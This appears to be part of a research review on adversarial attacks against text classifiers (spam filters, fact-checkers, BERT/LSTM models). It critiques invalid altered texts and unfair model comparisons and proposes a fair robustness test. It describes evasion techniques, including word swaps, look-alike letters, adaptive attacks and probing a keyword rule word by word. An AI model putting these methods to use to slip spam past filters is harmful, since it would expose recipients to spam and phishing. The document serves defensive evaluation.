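Przybyła and colleagues checked some of the altered texts from their BODEGA benchmark by hand. They took the 20 highest-scoring texts from each of the four tasks, all from BERT-Attack's attacks on the LSTM, and judged that 66 of the 80 (82.5%) had kept their meaning well enough. Texts closer to the original score higher on the benchmark, so these should be among the attack's best, and a random sample would probably contain more texts whose meaning had changed too much.

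The share of invalid texts depended heavily on the task. Of the 20 texts in each task, eight rumour threads and five fact-checking texts had changed too much, compared with one partisan news article and no propaganda sentences. Changing a single digit can alter a factual claim, while a news article makes its point many times. In one text, the evidence gave 1986 as the year of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters*, and the attack changed the year in the claim from 1986 to 1987. The LSTM then correctly switched its answer to say that the evidence refutes the claim.

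BeamAttack almost always succeeded on the BODEGA tasks, but human judges in a shared competition found that only 7% of its fact-checking texts kept their meaning. Another 63% changed it, and 30% were nonsense. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the language model proposed words that fit the context but had a different or opposite meaning, and that deleting words broke the grammar.

Researchers can remove many invalid texts before the main test. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, an annotator read 690 rewritten claims, 30 for each of 23 persuasion techniques. The researchers dropped the eight techniques whose rewrites kept the correct label 80% of the time or less. Rewrites from the other 15 techniques kept it 90.2% of the time.

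### What a spammer needs

Altered texts also look strange. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected that a computer had changed 60.3% of the altered reviews, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that such texts are no real threat where people read them, because an awkwardly worded phishing email, for example, would arouse suspicion.

A spam message has to be readable, but it may not need to sound natural. Much spam is already badly written, and a recipient who wants the product may not care. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that people who download illegal PDF files know that someone has altered them, but don't mind as long as the content is intact. This argument is stronger for an advert than for an email that has to pass as a message from a bank.

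A spammer needs an altered message to stay readable and offer the same thing, which is more demanding than keeping the label "spam". The search by Kuleshov and colleagues changed "herbs" to "weed" in an advert for a herbal product. A reader would probably still have called the advert spam but might have expected a different product. Researchers studying altered spam should therefore ask readers what the message offers and how they would respond. Morris, Hauser, Dyrmishi, Mozes and their colleagues used reviews and news, so their results don't show how often altered spam would still serve its purpose.

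### Do invalid texts favour shallow or deep models?

Invalid texts make any classifier look easier to fool. They distort a comparison if they make up a larger share of one model's recorded failures than of another's. Suppose an attack overturns 90% of a word-count model's correct answers and 80% of a deep model's. If 10% of the word-count model's failures and 30% of the deep model's are invalid, the attack's success rates with valid texts are 81% and 56%, so the deep model's lead grows from 10 points to 25. If the invalid shares are swapped, the rates are 63% and 72%, and the word-count model is ahead.

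An attack may have to change more words to fool a stronger model, and so have more chances to spoil the meaning. On short film reviews, TextBugger changed more words to fool the deep models than to fool logistic regression. But it changed the fewest words for the convolutional network on long reviews, and for the LSTM on toxic comments. More changes don't necessarily make a text invalid. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of changed words and whether readers gave the right label, although texts with more changes were less clear and more suspicious.

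A test can also count a correct answer as a failure, because a good classifier should change its answer when an attack reverses the meaning of a review. Mozes and colleagues' results are consistent with this. For the genetic attack, 86% of the reviews that fooled RoBERTa had kept their sentiment, compared with 98% of those that didn't fool it. The figures were 82% and 97% for BAE, and 58% and 90% for the human workers. The number of changes doesn't seem to explain these gaps, because among the reviews that kept their sentiment, the failed attempts had changed more words than the successful ones.

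If deep models follow the meaning of a text more closely than word-count models do, this effect would make them look less robust than they are. But a word-count model can also respond correctly to a reversed opinion. Attacks on it might even reverse more opinions, because the words with the largest weights in a review classifier often express opinions.

The check on BeamAttack is weak evidence that attacks on stronger models produce more invalid texts. About 96% of the texts the judges read came from attacks on a RoBERTa model trained on altered text, and very few of them kept their meaning. But too few texts came from attacks on weaker models to allow a comparison, and all the texts were from fact checking, where small changes often matter.

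None of these reader studies measured the share of invalid texts separately for shallow and deep models. Hauser and colleagues used only BERT, Dyrmishi and colleagues used only DistilBERT, and Mozes and colleagues used only RoBERTa. Morris and colleagues used TextFooler against BERT and the genetic attack against an LSTM, so the effect of the model can't be separated from that of the attack. Li and colleagues attacked both shallow and deep models but reported a single figure for all the altered texts that their workers read. If readers accept 90% of the altered texts for one model and 80% for another, a study would usually need only about 200 texts per model to detect the difference.

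## Are the comparisons between models fair?

Even if every altered text kept its meaning, the design of a test could still decide which model appears harder to fool. Researchers choose the messages, the alarm threshold, the attack and how long it may search, and any of these choices can favour one kind of classifier. Several published tables give enough detail to show how large this effect is.

### Tests that contain only spam

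The 2022 SMS study altered 225 messages, all of them spam, so a model that flagged every message would have looked perfectly robust. Some of the 31 models came close to doing that. A one-class support vector machine learns only from spam and flags any message that resembles it closely enough. The version that used word2vec vectors caught 85.3% of the spam altered with extra spaces, compared with 51.6% for RoBERTa. But in the study's larger test, it also flagged 7,395 of 9,780 legitimate messages.

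A program that flags messages at random flags the same share of spam as of legitimate mail, so the difference between the two rates would be about zero. These are the differences for five of the models:

| Model | Legitimate messages flagged | Spaced-out spam caught | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.5 |
| Support vector machine on TF-IDF word weights | 1.0% | 28.4% | 27.4 |
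| One-class support vector machine on word2vec vectors | 75.6% | 85.3% | 9.7 |
| LSTM trained from scratch | 0.8% | 9.8% | 9.0 |
| One-class support vector machine on three-word phrases | 98.8% | 76.4% | −22.4 |

RoBERTa now leads by a wide margin. The one-class model that uses three-word phrases flags legitimate messages more often than spaced-out spam. It would do better with all its answers reversed, catching 23.6% of the spaced-out spam and flagging 1.2% of legitimate messages. Subtracting the rates is only a rough correction, because most operators mind a blocked legitimate message more than a missed spam.

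The study also reports F1 scores and recommends them for unbalanced collections, but they add nothing when every message is spam. No flagged message can be a mistake, so the share of flagged messages that are spam is always 1. If r is the share of spam caught, the score becomes

F1 = 2r / (1 + r).

The formula converts RoBERTa's 51.6% to 68% and the one-class model's 85.3% to 92%, matching the published tables. One entry, for the support vector machine on TF-IDF weights, is 94% where the formula gives 89%, probably by mistake. The conversion never changes how the models rank, but it makes weak results look better, raising the LSTM's 9.8% to 18%.

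RoBERTa still leads the ordinary support vector machine after this correction. The support vector machine flagged 104 of 10,021 legitimate messages, and RoBERTa flagged 8 of 10,022. If RoBERTa's threshold were lowered until it also flagged 104, it would catch at least as much spam as before. The comparison is less clear for a random forest trained on spam and unlabelled messages, with word2vec vectors as input. It caught 89.8% of the paraphrased spam, compared with RoBERTa's 83.6%, but it flagged 4.9% of legitimate messages, about 60 times RoBERTa's rate. The published figures don't show which model would catch more spam if both flagged the same share of legitimate messages.

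The 2026 tests by Salman and colleagues also altered only spam, but three of their models had nearly equal false-alarm rates: 0.28% for the support vector machine on word counts, 0.34% for fastText and 0.30% for BERT. BERT's large lead on swapped letters is therefore fair in this respect. The LSTM's lead over BERT on look-alike letters is unfair because the LSTM flagged 2.90% of legitimate messages, nearly ten times BERT's rate.

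Combining models can mislead in the same way. When a message counted as spam if any one of several public models flagged it, going from three models to five increased the share of look-alike spam caught from 45.2% to 81.9%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 0.82% to 13.80%. Most of the additional false alarms probably come from one of the added models, which flags 13.02% of legitimate messages on its own.

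The cost depends on how common spam is. If a share s of all messages is spam, and a filter flags a share t of the spam and a share f of the legitimate messages, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

ts / (ts + f(1 − s)).

With 5% spam, the figure is 86% for the three models and 27% for the five. On a test set of only spam, it is 100% for both groups.

### Different test messages for different models

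The 2022 study describes one collection with one training set and one test set for all 31 models. Its confusion matrices, which count the right and wrong answers for each class, don't fit that description:

| Models | Spam messages | Legitimate messages | Share of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most shallow models, BERT, RoBERTa | 1,665 | About 10,000 | 14% |
| LSTMs and ordinary convolutional networks | 3,758 | 10,164 | 27% |
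| Two temporal convolutional networks and one combined network | 833 | 13,089 | 6% |

Three other deep models were tested on 1,665 spam messages and 12,256 legitimate ones. One shallow model was tested on 1,465 spam messages, and another on none. About 27% of the whole collection is spam, so the tests with fewer spam messages must have left many out.

F1 scores from these tests are not comparable because F1 depends on the share of spam, which differs between tests. The LSTM has an F1 of 97%, and a temporal convolutional network, a design for long sequences, has 80%. If the temporal network kept the same error rates on the LSTM's mix of spam and other messages, it would score 87%, so the difference in mix accounts for about 7 of the 17 points between them. Differences in mix explain almost none of the LSTM's lead over BERT, which scored 79%.

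All the models received the same 225 altered messages, so the differences between their test sets don't directly affect the main robustness results. But if the training sets differed as the test sets did, some models learned from much more spam than others, and the robustness results would reflect training data as well as model design. The LSTM caught 95.6% of the spam in its own test set and BERT caught 66.8% in its own, but BERT led on the 225 messages before they were altered, 89.8% to 75.1%. It is hard to say which of these results reflect the models and which reflect the data.

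The 2026 study has a similar problem. Salman and colleagues describe the spam that they altered as 300 messages drawn at random from the 5,000 spam messages in their test set. A random sample of that size should give catch rates within about five points of those for the full set. Several don't:

| Model | Spam caught, full test set | Spam caught, attack set before alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Public RoBERTa model | 68.2% | 99.7% |
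| BERT | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Support vector machine on word counts | 90.5% | 76.8% |
| Random forest on word counts | 86.5% | 61.7% |

So the attack set was harder for the word-count models even before anyone changed a letter. The set's size is also uncertain, because published rates such as 2.04% and 84.95% are possible with 392 messages but not with 300. The word-count models' initial disadvantage can't explain why BERT caught 95.9% of the spam with swapped letters and the support vector machine caught 18.1%, but it could determine which model scores higher when the results are closer.

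The false-alarm rates for combinations of the researchers' own models are also inconsistent. If one vote is enough to flag a message, a combination can't flag more legitimate messages than its members flag in total. The seven members' rates add up to 6.38%, but the paper gives 11.36% for all seven together, so the two figures can't come from the same models tested on the same messages.

### Texts made to fool another model

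A tester can save time by attacking one model and giving the altered texts to all the others. Kuleshov and colleagues show how misleading this can be. They made altered Yelp reviews for each of their four models and tested every model on every set. Each row shows the accuracy of all four models on the same kind of text:

| Texts made to fool | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word-level convolutional network | Character-level network |
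|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (original reviews) | 88.0% | 94.7% | 94.2% | 94.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 44.5% | 80.8% | 79.9% | 88.0% |
| LSTM | 81.1% | 33.2% | 85.2% | 91.0% |
| Word-level convolutional network | 78.2% | 82.5% | 34.5% | 90.0% |
| Character-level network | 81.9% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 49.8% |

Which model looks worst depends on which one is attacked. When only naive Bayes is attacked, the LSTM keeps 80.8% accuracy and naive Bayes 44.5%, so deep models seem far more robust. The result reverses when only the LSTM is attacked, with 81.1% for naive Bayes and 33.2% for the LSTM.

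Leaving the attacked model out of each comparison doesn't solve the problem. Averaged over texts made to fool other models, naive Bayes has the lowest accuracy of the four, at 80.4%. Under direct attack, it ranks second, ahead of the LSTM and the word-level network. Its average is low partly because it was less accurate on clean texts. The texts made to fool other models lowered its accuracy by 7.6 points and the LSTM's by 10.8.

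Texts made to fool naive Bayes also lowered the LSTM's score by 13.9 points, while texts made to fool the LSTM lowered naive Bayes's score by only 6.9. This may be because naive Bayes relies on simple links between words and labels, which the LSTM also partly relies on, whereas some of the LSTM's mistakes depend on particular combinations of words.

Some of the closest comparisons between simpler filters and deep models use transferred texts. These include Ahmed and Pourmoafi's comparison on phishing emails, which was nearly a tie, and Rusert and colleagues' test of a word list on offensive tweets.

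### The same attack can be an unequal test

Direct attacks can also differ in effort. Przybyła and colleagues set no query limit in their BODEGA benchmark, arguing that real limits vary between services, and instead recorded how many queries each attack used. For rumour threads of either label, the highest-scoring attack on BERT scored 0.20 and the highest-scoring attack on Gemma 7B scored 0.21. But the attack on BERT used an average of 4,425 queries per thread, while the one on Gemma 7B used 977. With a limit of 1,000 queries, BERT might well have looked clearly harder to fool.

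*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), which tests a defence that rewrites incoming text, notes that researchers have no established protocol for testing text classifiers. It sets no limit on the attacker's queries, to make the test as hard as possible for the defence. It defines "adversarial accuracy" as 100% minus the attack success rate, whereas most papers report accuracy under attack, the share of all texts that the model still classifies correctly. If a model classifies 80% of texts correctly and an attack overturns half of those answers, its adversarial accuracy is 50% but its accuracy under attack is 40%.

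How thoroughly a program searches matters as much as the number of queries. In a separate comparison of search methods, Kuleshov and colleagues found that an LSTM's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell to 5.9% under their full search and 10.9% under a search that ranked the words first and took less computation. They did not run this comparison on naive Bayes. Its 44.5% accuracy comes from a different attack than the LSTM's 5.9%, so the gap between the two figures doesn't by itself show that naive Bayes is more robust.

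Running the same attack program on every model can still be unfair, because the program may work better against some models than others. Kuleshov and colleagues replace words with their neighbours in a set of word vectors. An LSTM that starts from pretrained vectors probably receives similar input for two neighbouring words, while naive Bayes has a separate weight for each, so this choice of replacements may make the LSTM harder to fool. But the program never adds words, and that may favour naive Bayes, because spammers attacked naive Bayes filters twenty years ago by adding words. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger.

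A linear model's exact worst-case accuracy shouldn't be compared with a deep network's accuracy under a search for successful alterations, because the search can miss some. But a tester can use the exact figure to check the search by running it on the linear model too. If the search leaves the linear model with 45% accuracy and the exact worst case is 40%, the search has missed a successful alteration for one text in twenty. It probably misses more on a deep network.

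### Attacks adapted to the defence

Researchers who study image classifiers have dealt with this problem for longer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using everything known about it. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker has to adapt again. The paper compares the final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data.

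*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains why running well-known attacks at their default settings is not enough. Designers tuned those settings against older defences, so the attacks may work badly or fail against a new one. Attacks also often fail because of a mistake the tester could correct. The paper therefore makes the defender responsible for showing that an attack failed because the defence works.

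*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tests thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks. For each one, the researchers read the paper and the code, listed reasons the defence might fail, and built an attack around them. They report results for every defence they selected at the start, not just the easy cases. They argue that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test behind it, but don't claim that the ideas underlying the defences are worthless.

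The same problem appears with text. A spelling checker sharply reduced TextBugger's success on film reviews, but the attack was not designed to get past one. *Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation* (2021) tests spelling correction against attackers who know about it and can make up to four changes per text. Correction offered negligible protection because the attacker could fool the corrector too. The paper's own defence, AdvGraph, which adds knowledge of likely alterations to the model's representation of a text, did better, but it would still need independent testing.

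Tests of text filters do not yet fully follow image researchers' advice. *Evasion Attacks* (October 2026) repeats the warning about weak tests and uses two gradient attacks on its image classifier, but it tests its spam filter only with a predefined set of changes.

Keyword rules need adapted attacks too, because deleting one word at a time reveals nothing when the remaining words still trigger the rule. Suppose a rule flags any message that contains at least two of the words "claim", "free" and "prize". An attacker can submit "Claim your free prize today" from the beginning, adding one word each time. The first alarm comes at "Claim your free", which shows that "free" matters. After replacing "free", the attacker can repeat the process and find "prize". This method is a yes-or-no version of DeepWordBug's head score.

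No single attack will suit every model, so a tester should run several and count the model as wrong on any text where at least one succeeds. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first three of five texts and another fools it on the last three. Each leaves 40% accuracy on its own, but together they fool the model on all five texts, so the combined accuracy is zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends combining attacks this way.

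### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give every model the same training and test messages, with both spam and legitimate mail. The test messages should come from a later period than the training messages, and the two sets should not share near-duplicates. The legitimate mail should include harmless oddities such as typing errors, foreign names and accented letters, because a filter that treats all unusual spelling as spam would otherwise look robust.

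The shallow models should include naive Bayes, logistic regression and a support vector machine, each with words and with short runs of characters as input. The deep models should include a convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer, in word, sub-word and character or byte versions where possible, with the transformer tested both with and without pretraining. The test should also include a current large language model. Each classifier should run both with and without the same program for replacing look-alike characters and removing invisible ones, so that nobody mistakes better text cleaning for a better model.

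Before the attacks, the tester would set every model's threshold so that it flags the same share of legitimate mail, say 0.5%. The tester should choose the thresholds on one set of legitimate messages and check them on another. If the second set has 10,000 messages, a filter with a true rate of 0.5% would flag about 50 of them, usually between 36 and 64. A keyword list that gives only a yes-or-no result can't be adjusted so finely, so the tester can measure the share of legitimate mail it flags and set the other models to match.

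The attacks would then proceed as follows:

1. Apply the same fixed alterations to the spam for every model.
2. Run the same search directly against each model.
3. Run an attack designed for each model's likely weaknesses, such as added words for a linear filter, unlisted synonyms for a keyword rule and chosen misspellings for a byte-level network.
4. Give each model the texts that fooled the others.

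A spam message would count as caught only if the model flagged every valid version of it. All attacks on a model would share one query limit, and the results should show how many messages got through after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. The attacker should see the model's scores in one round and only its labels in another. The tester should count preparation queries separately, because a spammer can use the same preparation for many messages.

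Human readers should check the same number of randomly chosen successful alterations for each model, without knowing which model each one fooled. They must also be able to do the task. In a study by Kuleshov and colleagues, people asked to tell real news from fake correctly labelled only 64% of the original articles and 58% of the altered ones, so their answers are weak evidence of whether an alteration changed the correct label. Spam is easier to judge, and readers can also check whether an altered message still makes the same offer.

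Finally, the test needs a rule-based filter that somebody maintains, because it would be unfair to compare a newly trained transformer with an old list of forbidden words. After each round of attacks, a person would get a fixed amount of time to study some of the altered spam and add or remove rules, while the learned models retrain on the same messages. The attackers would then start again against the updated filters. The false-alarm limit would still apply, so the person would have to remove a rule that catches "pr1ze" but also blocks ordinary messages about prices.
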